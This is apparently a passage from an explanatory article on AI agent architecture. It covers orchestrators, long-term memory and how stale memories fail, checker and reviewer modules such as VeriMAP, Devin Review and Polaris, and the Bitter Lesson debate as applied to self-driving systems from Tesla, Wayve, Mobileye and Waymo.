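| Which agent should act next? | FileSurfer |
| What should that agent do? | Read the operator's conditions in the PDF that WebSurfer downloaded |

A counter goes up whenever the Orchestrator finds a loop or a lack of progress. Once the count passes two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again. This keeps a long history of failures from distracting them, but they also lose any useful detail that the Orchestrator didn't record.

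Magentic-One, using GPT-4o and o1-preview, answered 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a set of practical research problems on which people score 92%. That was close to the best systems of the time. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simple version that only picked the next agent, and performance fell by 31%. They attribute the drop to the missing ledgers, but the simple version also lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions for the other agents. Removing individual specialists lowered performance by 21% to 39%. Removing an agent also removed its tools, so these results show that the tools were useful but not that each set needed its own agent.

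When GPT-4o classified the errors in Magentic-One's logs, the most common was repeating actions that weren't working, even though the Orchestrator uses its ledgers to check for repetition at every step. The second most common was declaring a task finished without enough checking. Magentic-One is also slow and expensive. Most problems take dozens of model calls, and a task costs perhaps several dollars. Microsoft's *Magentic-One* page lists it as experimental.

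Magentic-One's most useful idea may be to have one agent per kind of tool, so only WebSurfer has to deal with buttons, menus and scrolling. Many other systems borrow roles from human teams, such as a researcher and a data analyst, and both of those may need a browser. Dividing work by tool is fairly close to Parnas's advice to hide a difficult design decision inside one module. Fourney and colleagues found this division cleaner in their own experience, but they didn't test it against a team with human-style roles.

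Both ledgers last for only one task. In a test on simulated websites, the agents had to rediscover how to find a user's profile or a discussion thread each time a new task required it. Fourney and colleagues propose long-term memory as the remedy.

### Long-term memory as a component

A long-term memory stores information from one session and puts some of it into the model's context in a later one. Its designer has to decide what the system saves, when it retrieves entries and who can edit them.

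After the Leeds trip, for example, a model might read the conversation and write two entries: "turned down a 07:15 departure" and "has a railcard". Writing down everything preserves more but makes the right entry harder to find. For retrieval, the system can load a whole file at the start of each session or search for entries related to the current request. A common search method turns the request and every entry into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the entries whose vectors point in the most similar direction:

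similarity(q, m) = q · m / (|q| |m|)

In the formula, q is the vector for the request and m is the vector for a memory. The formula doesn't measure whether the memory is still true. If the traveller's railcard has expired, the memory of it is still just as similar to a request for cheap tickets. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to manage outdated memories, makes this point about retrieval by relevance in general.

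Three current products handle these decisions quite differently.

| Product | What the system stores | When the model sees it | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary built from past chats; details that users ask it to save | When ChatGPT judges it relevant | Users, through the summary, saved memories and original sources |
| Claude Code | Instruction files that people write; notes that Claude writes | Main files at the start of each session, others when needed | Users, and Claude for its own notes |
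| Claude Managed Agents | Files that agents write | When an agent reads the files | Developers |

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of details that ChatGPT usually saved only after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which builds up memories from many past chats. In 2026 OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a version that also updates memories as time passes. Once July is over, "You're going to Singapore" becomes "You went to Singapore", so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there.

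Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, correct recall of facts rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the new one. The rate at which it followed preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, so the new system still fails to follow a preference more than a quarter of the time.

Users can correct ChatGPT's memory, but they can't see all of it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary can omit details and that the list of sources under a response may not show everything that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete its source. Deleting a chat may not delete a separate memory saved from it. A user who wanted to remove every trace of an old address might have to delete the saved memory and the chat, then check the summary, stored files and connected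 apps such as Gmail.

Claude Code's memory is easier to inspect because it consists of text files. People write the instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps its own notes separately. *Claude Code Memory*, a guide on a personal website, explains that only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file load at the start of a session, so that file works as an index to the others. Users can edit or delete any of the notes.

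The model may not follow an instruction even when it can read it. Anthropic describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. To block an action reliably, a user has to write a hook, a piece of code that runs before the tool does. A spending limit in a memory file is therefore no more binding than the £120 limit in the booking agent's prompt.

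Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers who build their own agents, also stores memories as files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that developers can export and manage these memories, and that agents can share what they learn. Sharing saves agents from rediscovering the same solution, as Magentic-One's agents had to, but it could also spread one agent's false note to all the others. Anthropic (2026) also uses "dreaming" for a process that verifies and adds to memories between sessions. This can help, but *PACMI* cautions that repeated rewriting by a language model may introduce errors.

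### What tests of memory have found

Until recently, most tests of long-term memory measured whether a system could find a fact from an earlier conversation. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that two well-known tests include few changes to the facts. LongMemEval spreads its updates over at most two sessions before the question, and PersonaMem over at most three. A system could therefore score well on both and still often miss changes in the facts about a person.

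Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this directly with 400 invented cases. In one, a user talks about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped. In half the test the new remark concerns the same thing as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the other half it concerns something different that affects the old fact, as the broken leg does. The researchers hid both remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation and asked about each case in three ways:

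- A direct question: does the user still cycle to work?
- A false premise: since the user cycles every day, what bicycle maintenance plan would suit them?
- An ordinary request: what would be a good commute this week?

The table averages the results over both kinds of change. LightMem is an existing memory system, while CUPMEM is a prototype that Chao and colleagues built. Both run on GPT-4o-mini.

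| System | Direct question (% correct) | False premise (% correct) | Ordinary request (% correct) | Overall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model in the test, usually went along with a false premise, though it could often identify the premise as outdated when asked directly. Newer models may do better. This matters in ordinary use because people's questions often contain assumptions, including ones they haven't thought to update.

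Chao and colleagues also tested four other memory systems on GPT-4o-mini, and none beat the plain model. The comparison is a little unfair to the memory systems, because the full conversations didn't fit in GPT-4o-mini's context and the researchers cut some irrelevant sessions for the plain model while keeping the two relevant ones. The memory systems might also do better with a stronger model.

LightMem's records show that it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time for direct questions and questions with false premises. But when it had that information and the question contained a false premise, it still failed in 99% of cases. Much of the problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored the new remark. It found the relevant old entry 60.5% of the time but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The store then held both the old and new facts, with nothing to indicate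 which was current.

Agents can act on outdated memories even when the current context contains the correct information. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes an agent that does this with a user's stored "usual airline". Agents can also fail to use correct memories. In the hardest cases of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one system had retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 runs, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this. In some easier cases, agents that received a complete transcript still ignored up to half of the facts they needed. A test that checks only whether the memory returns the right entry will overstate how much the memory helps.

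False entries can also get in when the system writes to its memory. *When Does Memory Help?* compared two ways of extracting facts from records, some of them deliberately corrupted with outdated values. Fixed text patterns rejected many of the corrupted records, while a language model accepted them. The measured harm was 0.20 with the language model and at most 0.05 with the patterns. The experiment was small, and the harm from the language model was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the flexibility that lets a language model understand unusual sentences plausibly also lets it accept malformed records.

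CUPMEM tries to settle conflicts before anyone asks a question. When the user mentions a broken leg, a model looks for stored facts that the injury might affect, including ones on other subjects, such as the commute. It then decides whether to keep each fact, replace it, mark it as outdated or mark the current situation as unknown. Later answers can rely only on facts still marked as active. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with gains of more than 70 percentage points on both direct questions and false premises. But on ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM reached only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. Even with an accurate record of the broken leg, the model evidently may not use it when planning a commute.

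The score also comes from a test that Chao and colleagues designed, and some of its cases are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could just as well be on holiday. A system that revised its memories this readily might do well on the test but delete true facts in real use.

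*PACMI* recommends keeping outdated memories and recording their status, because they can still be useful. For example, a user with a broken leg may want cycling advice again once it heals. The method gives each memory one of four states and tracks which memories depend on which, so that a change to one can alter the status of others. The paper's test supplied those dependencies in advance, but a commercial assistant would have to infer that a broken leg affects a commute.

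## Separate modules for checking

CUPMEM checks stored facts before a model relies on them. Many agents also check finished work, using a checker, which is a module that judges another module's output before the system uses it. MAP's Monitor is one example. Companies also call their checkers critics, verifiers, reviewers or supervisors. Some checkers run on the same language model as the module they check, so it isn't obvious why they should find anything that module missed.

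### Why a second look can help

Judging an answer can be much easier than producing it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a group of agents working on this equation from a collection of mathematics olympiad problems:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The task is to find a value of x that never solves the equation, whatever number a is. One approach is to rearrange the equation so that a stands alone:

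a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4)

The agent answered 2 and −2, the values of x that make the denominator zero. But substituting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every a. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, so 2 is the only correct answer. Someone who couldn't have found the two candidates could still reject −2 by substituting it into the equation.

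Other judgements are nearly as hard as the work itself. MAP's Evaluator, for example, judged positions much less reliably than its Monitor judged moves.

A reviewer can also benefit from a fresh context. After hours of work, a coding agent's context contains its early assumptions, old error messages and abandoned ideas. Yan argues that a reviewer without this history has to work out what the code does from the code itself. It may then question things the writer took for granted, including a user's instruction to do something insecure. He adds that models make worse decisions as their contexts grow. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own earlier output too leniently, which also supports starting fresh. But a fresh context can't fill gaps in what the model learned during training.

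### Errors that both modules miss

Suppose 10% of a module's outputs are wrong, a checker catches 80% of the errors, and the system corrects every error it catches. Then 2% of the outputs remain wrong. Now suppose half the errors come from blind spots that the module and the checker share. If the checker misses all of these but still catches 80% of the others, 6% of the outputs remain wrong: 5% from the shared blind spots and 1% from the other errors.

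In general, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, b the share of those errors that are shared blind spots, and c the share of the remaining errors that the checker catches:

errors left = e × [b + (1 − b)(1 − c)] = 0.10 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2] = 0.06

Adding another checker with the same blind spots would only reduce the 6% to 5.2%. A checker with different blind spots that caught 80% of what was left would reduce it to 1.2%.

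The olympiad problem is an example of a shared blind spot. In one version of the system, the agent that produced the answer and the checker that reviewed it both ran on GPT-4o-mini. The checker approved both numbers because both make the denominator zero, the same incomplete reasoning that had led to the mistake. It could have used its Python and algebra tools to substitute −2 into the equation, but it didn't.

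Yan is more optimistic about using one model twice. He argues that two agents on the same model aren't biased in the way that one person doing both jobs would be, because models "don't have egos". He attributes any bias they share to training, which he assumes is now of high quality. But a model can repeat a mistake without having an ego, as the checker in the olympiad example did. Better training should reduce the number of errors, but the model may still be unable to recognise the ones that remain. Tsui's models, for example, missed most of the errors that models had left uncorrected, even when the errors appeared to be someone else's. Xu and colleagues also cite Stechly and others, who found that models struggle to verify their own reasoning and plans reliably.

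A checker can also reject correct work. If the checker in the first example also objected to 20% of correct outputs, it would raise 8 justified objections and 18 false alarms per 100 outputs. A system that automatically revised every output the checker objected to might well do more harm than good.

### Tests, rules and opinions

Some checkers run a test or apply a rule, like the booking agent's code that adds up the fares. Others read the output and judge it. A rule can catch an error even when the model that made the error rates its own reasoning as sound, but someone has to write the rule.

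Xu and colleagues had a language model write the rules for their system, VeriMAP (which is different from MAP). A planner running on GPT-4.1 divides a task into subtasks and specifies in advance the conditions each result must satisfy. It writes some conditions as Python code, which the system runs, and others in ordinary language, which a model judges. GPT-4o-mini then does the subtasks. If a result fails any check, GPT-4o-mini gets the reasons and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner can write a new plan. On the olympiad problem, a Python check substituted both numbers into the equation and rejected −2, and the next attempt gave the correct answer.

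The table compares VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 working alone and with two simpler divided systems. One has no checker, and the other has a checker that reads each subtask's instructions and gives an opinion, and can use tools to do so.

| Test | GPT-4.1 alone (% correct) | Divided, no checker (% correct) | Divided, opinion checker (% correct) | VeriMAP (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions that need several documents) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
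| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programming) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

The opinion checker helped on four of the five tests. The gain was large on GSM8K, but it mostly recovered accuracy lost by dividing the work, since GPT-4.1 alone still did better. The checker didn't help on BigCodeBench-Hard, where it wrongly approved programs in 71.62% of tasks and never rejected a correct one. These figures appear to be shares of all tasks, because the system failed to solve exactly 71.62% of them. If so, the checker approved every program it saw.

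VeriMAP's checks were stricter but not very accurate on the same test. They approved wrong programs in 22.97% of tasks and rejected correct ones in 21.62%. VeriMAP solved 31.1% of the tasks without replanning and 40.5% with it. On the same reading, the checks rejected more than half of its correct programs and about 60% to 70% of its wrong ones, so a rejection was only weak evidence that a program was faulty.

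Part of VeriMAP's advantage may therefore come from extra attempts. A checker that approves everything never triggers a new plan, so a system with a stricter checker gets more chances to succeed. Without replanning, VeriMAP beat the system with the opinion checker by less than three percentage points on BigCodeBench-Hard. Giving both systems the same number of attempts would separate the effect of better checks from that of more attempts.

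Using code for checks doesn't remove shared blind spots if a model writes the code. A planner that misunderstands a task can write a check that consistently tests for the wrong thing. On the olympiad problems, VeriMAP ran about 11 Python checks per task and still approved wrong answers in 55.4% of tasks. The opinion checker sometimes does better. It beat VeriMAP on MultiHopRAG by 10 percentage points with o3 as planner and by 14.4 with Claude Sonnet 4. MultiHopRAG questions leave little for code to test, and with GPT-4.1 as planner, nearly all of VeriMAP's checks on them were in ordinary language.

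### Devin Review

Cognition sells a reviewer called Devin Review, which also checks Devin's work. Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) that Devin writes. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security vulnerabilities. Cognition got the best results when the reviewer and the writer shared no context beforehand. The reviewer starts from the changed code and looks up anything else it needs.

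Devin then decides which of the reported bugs to fix. It has the user's instructions, so it can ignore objections to something the user wanted or to code outside the task. Yan considers this step essential, because without it the two agents can get stuck in a loop or disobey the user. But this step also brings back the assumptions that the reviewer's fresh context was meant to exclude. In the train-fare program, a reviewer might warn that one function returns pence while another expects pounds. Devin could dismiss the warning if it was still assuming that both used pounds.

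The figures also don't show how accurate the reviewer is. Yan gives no false-alarm rate or estimate of how many bugs the reviewer misses, and he doesn't say who judged which bugs were severe. He says the system often goes through several rounds of review and finds new bugs each time. Earlier rounds may have missed those bugs, or Devin's fixes may have introduced them. Or a model told to look for bugs may nearly always report some.

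Yan also doesn't report a control. Useful controls would include giving the same reviewer the writer's full context, and letting Devin spend the same number of tokens rechecking its code in its original session. Song's experiment found little advantage in a fresh session. The advantage could be larger for Devin, since its context may have built up over hours of work, but Cognition's figures don't measure it.

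### Polaris

The American company Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that phone patients to ask about their medicines, explain how to prepare for procedures or book appointments. Its system, Polaris, combines a main conversational model with specialist models. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, whose main model had 70 to 100 billion parameters. The specialists covered subjects including medication, laboratory results, nutrition, privacy and hospital policy, and brought the total to over a trillion parameters.

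Suppose a patient mentions taking 100 milligrams a day of doxylamine, an antihistamine. Speech-recognition software turns the words into text, and a medication specialist compares the dose with the recommended daily maximum of 75 milligrams. It passes its finding to the main model, which writes the reply. In a company test of this case, Polaris offered to connect the patient to a nurse, while GPT-4 gave general advice about consulting a doctor and moved on to blood sugar.

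Another specialist, which decides when a nurse should take over, consists of three models. One checks for symptoms after every turn and has to distinguish a patient whose neck hurts from one who calls a problem at work "a pain in the neck". If it finds a symptom, the main model asks a set of follow-up questions, and a second model tracks whether the patient has answered them. A third then decides whether to transfer the call. Because these models are trained separately for different tasks, they should be less likely to repeat the main model's mistakes than a second call to it would be.

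Hippocratic AI ran the 2024 evaluation itself. More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians pretended to be patients, knowing they were talking to an AI, and rated over 3,475 conversations. The company randomly chose 60 of the nurses to also have similar calls with human nurses.

| Advice given during the call | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
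|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 81.16% | 96.94% | 96.20% |
| Incorrect but harmless | 14.72% | 1.74% | 2.19% |
| Could cause minor harm | 4.12% | 1.28% | 1.46% |
| Could cause severe harm | 0% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

The comparison favours Polaris overall, but it has weaknesses. The company excluded participants whose first calls lasted fewer than 20 turns, and some of those calls may have ended early because they went badly. Far fewer people rated the human nurses, so the lack of severe errors among them isn't strong evidence that they were safer. The evaluation also didn't test the main model without its specialists.

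Separate tests compared Polaris with GPT-4 on particular tasks. Polaris recognised excessive doses of over-the-counter medicines in 82% of cases and GPT-4 in 38%. GPT-4 did slightly better at checking whether patients were following their prescriptions, with 97% against 94%. Polaris had both medical training and specialist models, so these tests don't show which made the difference.

The company later published figures comparing the main model alone with the whole of Polaris 4, which has more than 30 specialists, now called supervisors (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*).

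| Task | Main model alone (% errors) | Polaris 4 (% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Medications | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Transferring calls to a human | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| Booking appointments | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Filling in forms | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Clarifying unclear speech | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Recognising medical terms in speech | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The paper combines several kinds of evaluation, including audits of live calls and simulations, and doesn't make clear whether the main model alone was tested on the same calls as the full system, so the two medication figures may not be comparable. If they are, the rest of Polaris removes 99.7% of the main model's medication errors, which would be an extraordinary result for any checker, and blind spots that every part shares can account for at most 0.3% of those errors.

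The company's other figures show how much the choice of test matters. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* scores Polaris 4 at only 87.19% on drug safety and 95.56% on recognising when to escalate a call. The 2026 paper also compares Polaris 4's 99.9% rate of correct advice with 81.16% for human clinicians, but the human figure comes from the 2024 role-play.

The improvement in booking appointments is easier to explain, because a checker can look for the appointment in the scheduling system and correct a mismatch during the call. Most clinical questions have no such record. In a recruitment announcement, Hippocratic AI (2026) said that the specialists check the main model "deterministically, on every clinical claim". Ordinary code can guarantee that a check runs every time, but not that its result is correct, because the specialists are themselves language models.

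Polaris also has to avoid transferring patients unnecessarily. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the share of calls needing a transfer or a human review within a day fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The company presents this as reducing needless work for staff. The rate could also fall if the system missed urgent cases, but the company says escalation errors fell too, from 0.32% with Polaris 3 to 0.07% with Polaris 4.

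The last row of the table shows a weakness that extra specialists can't easily fix. If the speech recogniser mistakes one drug's name for another's, every specialist that reads the transcript starts with the same error. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that many apparent reasoning errors begin this way. Asking the patient to repeat or spell the name can help because it adds new information, whereas another model reading the same transcript may only confirm the error.

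Hippocratic AI announced its latest version, Polaris 6 Ultra, on 2 November 2026. The company says it has a main model with 671 billion parameters, 30 supervisor models and 142 monitors that watch live calls (Pennic, 2026, *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*). Some of the reported gains did not come from the supervisors. The company credits further training of the main model with an 18-point rise on its own healthcare test. It also says that a new speech recogniser that uses the patient's medical record reduced misheard medications and symptoms from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls.

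## Designed boundaries and end-to-end training

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit more computation keep beating designs based on human ideas of how thinking works. His argument had already given reason to expect gains like the one Polaris 6 got from further training of its main model. If it holds for agents too, their planners, memories and critics are temporary aids, and companies that build products around them will eventually have to remove them.

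### The bitter lesson as an argument

Sutton wrote about AI research as a whole, before anyone sold agents built on language models. Applied to them, his argument runs as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving.
2. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and methods based on search and learning overtake it.
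3. Dividing an agent into a planner, a memory and a critic builds in a human idea of how thinking works.
4. More general methods will therefore overtake agents divided in this way.

He supports the second premise with cases from four fields. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

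The first premise is true of training over many years, but a product also has to make each decision within a fixed time and on the hardware it has. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as too slow to control a car in real time. Waymo's largest driving models are also too big to run in its cars, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them.

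Sutton's four cases support the second premise, but the winning methods kept more human design than his summary suggests. He acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image and so builds in the assumption that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a tree search with separate networks for proposing moves and judging positions, much like MAP's Actor and Evaluator. Its designers chose that division and then trained the networks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the successes had all needed a great deal of human ingenuity and that a fair comparison should count everything a method requires.

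The third premise holds better for some modules than for others. MAP's division into six jobs is clearly a theory of planning, and its history fits Sutton's argument. The modules helped GPT-4, but Gemini 3 Flash later solved nearly all the PlanBench problems without them. A calculator, a module that hides which ticket seller an agent deals with, and a block on the payment tool are not theories of thinking, and Sutton's examples give no reason to expect that a better model will make them useless.

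Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only about performance, and an interface can be worth keeping for other reasons. A stronger booking model would break the £120 limit less often, but a company may still want code that makes breaking it impossible. Adding two fares with a few lines of code takes almost no computation, however good the model is at arithmetic. Separate modules are also easier to repair. If a ticket seller changes how it reports prices, a programmer can fix the module that reads them, whereas changing the weights of a single large network could affect everything it does.

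Sutton writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though he thinks they usually do in practice. An interface kept for safety or repair can still lower performance, because it discards information that the next module could have used. Engineers have argued about this tradeoff longer in self-driving cars than in any other commercial field.

### What a handover can hide

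In the traditional design for a self-driving car, a perception module turns camera and other sensor data into a description of the scene. A prediction module estimates where other road users will go. A planning module then chooses a path, which a controller turns into steering and braking. Engineers can build and test each module separately, but each one passes only part of its information to the next.

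| Handover | What it usually contains | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Perception to prediction | A list of objects with their types, positions and speeds | Doubt about what an object is; faint shapes that didn't make the list |
| Prediction to planning | A likely path for each road user | Less likely paths; how other drivers would react to the car |
| Planning to control | A path and a speed | The reason for them, such as a suspected patch of ice |

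Suppose the perception module gives an 80% chance that a shape in the road is a plastic bag and a 20% chance that it is a child. If it passes on only the likelier label, the planner treats the shape as a bag and drives on. But if unnecessary braking carries a penalty of 1 and hitting a child a penalty of 10,000, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000, so the car should brake. Each module could still pass its own tests, because perception chose the likelier label and the planner responded correctly to a bag. The designers could fix this case by passing on both probabilities, but they would have to anticipate the need for them and for every other detail that might matter.

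In end-to-end training, the designers don't have to decide which details matter, because the final result determines what each part learns. Let z₁ be the output of perception, z₂ the output of prediction, a the car's action and L a measure of how bad that action was. Training adjusts the perception module's weights, θ₁, according to their effect on L:

∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂z₂ × ∂z₂/∂z₁ × ∂z₁/∂θ₁

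The formula, read from right to left, shows how a small change in the weights affects the description of the scene, then the prediction, then the action, and finally the result. If leaving out the 20% chance of a child leads to bad driving, training pushes the perception module toward reporting it. The calculation fails where a module picks a single label, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the label. Developers therefore replace the list of objects with vectors. The vectors can carry uncertainty and detail that no programmer specified, but people can't read them.

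"End-to-end" can refer to two designs, which people often confuse in public debate. In one, a single network turns sensor data directly into steering. In the other, engineers train several distinct parts together through the interfaces between them.

### Tesla, Wayve and Mobileye

Tesla replaced its modular self-driving code with an end-to-end design. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

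A delivery van blocking a narrow street shows what he may have meant. The car can wait or cross the centre line to get past. The right choice depends on how far ahead the car can see, how long the van is likely to stay and how impatient the drivers behind are. A programmer would have to assign a weight to each of these factors, while a network trained on human driving can learn the trade-off from examples. The British company Wayve has from the start trained one model for the whole driving task, and argues that this makes it easier to adapt to new cities and driving conditions.

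A network that learns from human drivers also learns from bad ones. Many people roll through stop signs, so somebody has to use human knowledge to decide which recordings the network should imitate. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, makes a similar argument against Tesla's approach. In the slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that the "glue code" engineers write to connect modules has moved elsewhere rather than disappeared.

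Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, also co-wrote the MRKL paper. He and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the company's technology chief, have argued for divided systems since the early excitement about ChatGPT. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) concluded that end-to-end learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-driving. The forum thread *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* quotes this conclusion. They called neural networks crucial but wanted them inside "a well-engineered architecture".

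The following year Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, described the choice between a single model and a compound AI system as a trade-off between bias and variance. These are the two avoidable parts of a learned system's expected error:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from wrong assumptions in the design, such as assuming that drivers always keep to their lanes. Variance is error from the particular examples the system happened to learn from. A divided design makes more assumptions, so it tends to have more bias and less variance. Suppose the avoidable error after n units of training data is 1 + 1,000/n for an end-to-end system and 5 + 100/n for a divided one. The divided system then has less error with 100 units of data (6 against 11) but more with 1,000 units (5.1 against 2).

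In these terms, Mobileye's argument and Sutton's are closer than they look. More data shrinks the variance but not the bias, so the end-to-end system should eventually perform better, as Sutton would predict. But a company can have a huge amount of data about motorways and almost none about a child running out from behind an ice-cream van. For rare events, n may stay small for a long time, and those events largely determine how long a car can drive without a serious failure. The formula doesn't settle whether simulation can supply enough examples of them.

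Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system in which sensing, planning and acting are separate components with their own models, combined with end-to-end learning. The company's slides also compare Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye on cost, modularity and time between failures. Mobileye is selling a product in these documents, and the slides class its design and Waymo's as compound systems, unlike Tesla's.

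### Waymo's middle course

Waymo has moved a long way towards larger models. It once had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and detecting when a light turned green, an approach it now calls "modular spaghetti" and considers impossible to maintain at scale. It argues, much as Sutton does, that data should determine what matters instead of "brittle human priors". But Waymo rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering, because people can't easily tell how such a network makes its decisions.

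Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company combines the two approaches. The parts of its main model exchange vectors, and training adjusts all of them together, so the interfaces can keep information that a designer failed to list. The model also produces a readable description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo uses it for simulation and for checking the car's plans. A separate validation layer in the car compares every proposed path with physical constraints and traffic laws, and can block any path that violates them or risks a collision.

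This is an example of an interface that a company keeps for safety after giving up most of the others. How much protection it offers depends on how independent the check is. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says that its main model produces some of the signals for validating paths. If the model failed to detect a cyclist, a check that relied on the same description of the scene would approve a path that hit the cyclist. Waymo doesn't explain how much of the layer's information comes from elsewhere, such as directly from the lidar, which measures distances with lasers.

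The same question applies to Waymo's Critic, a model that looks for bad driving in records of real and simulated trips. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from one foundation model, so they may share blind spots, as the two copies of GPT-4o-mini did on the olympiad problem.

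Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. This figure describes the whole service, including the lidar, the detailed maps and the choice of cities, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar", according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo published no trial measurements with his statement. Axios also points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has the longest record.

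### Two speeds, trained together

Waymo's main model has a fast part and a slow part, which the company calls System 1 and System 2. The fast part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar for immediate reactions. The slow part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast part may find enough room to pass, while the slow part can signal that the car should turn around. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

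Robot makers use a similar division. Helix, a model that the American humanoid robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that processes the scene and the spoken request seven to nine times a second. The fast part has only 80 million parameters and updates the movements of the robot's upper body 200 times a second, or about 25 times for every message from the slow part. Each update uses new camera images, so the fast part can correct the robot's grip on a slipping cup while the instruction to pick it up stays the same.

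The message between the two parts is a vector. Figure trains both parts together on recordings of people operating the robots, and errors in the robot's movements are used to adjust both the slow model and the fast one. The designers chose the number of parts, their sizes and their speeds, while training determines what the message means. Speed alone is a good reason for this boundary, since a 7-billion-parameter model could hardly run 200 times a second on a robot's own computer. Figure presented Helix through demonstrations, such as two robots putting away groceries, so its announcement doesn't show how much the division improves on other designs.

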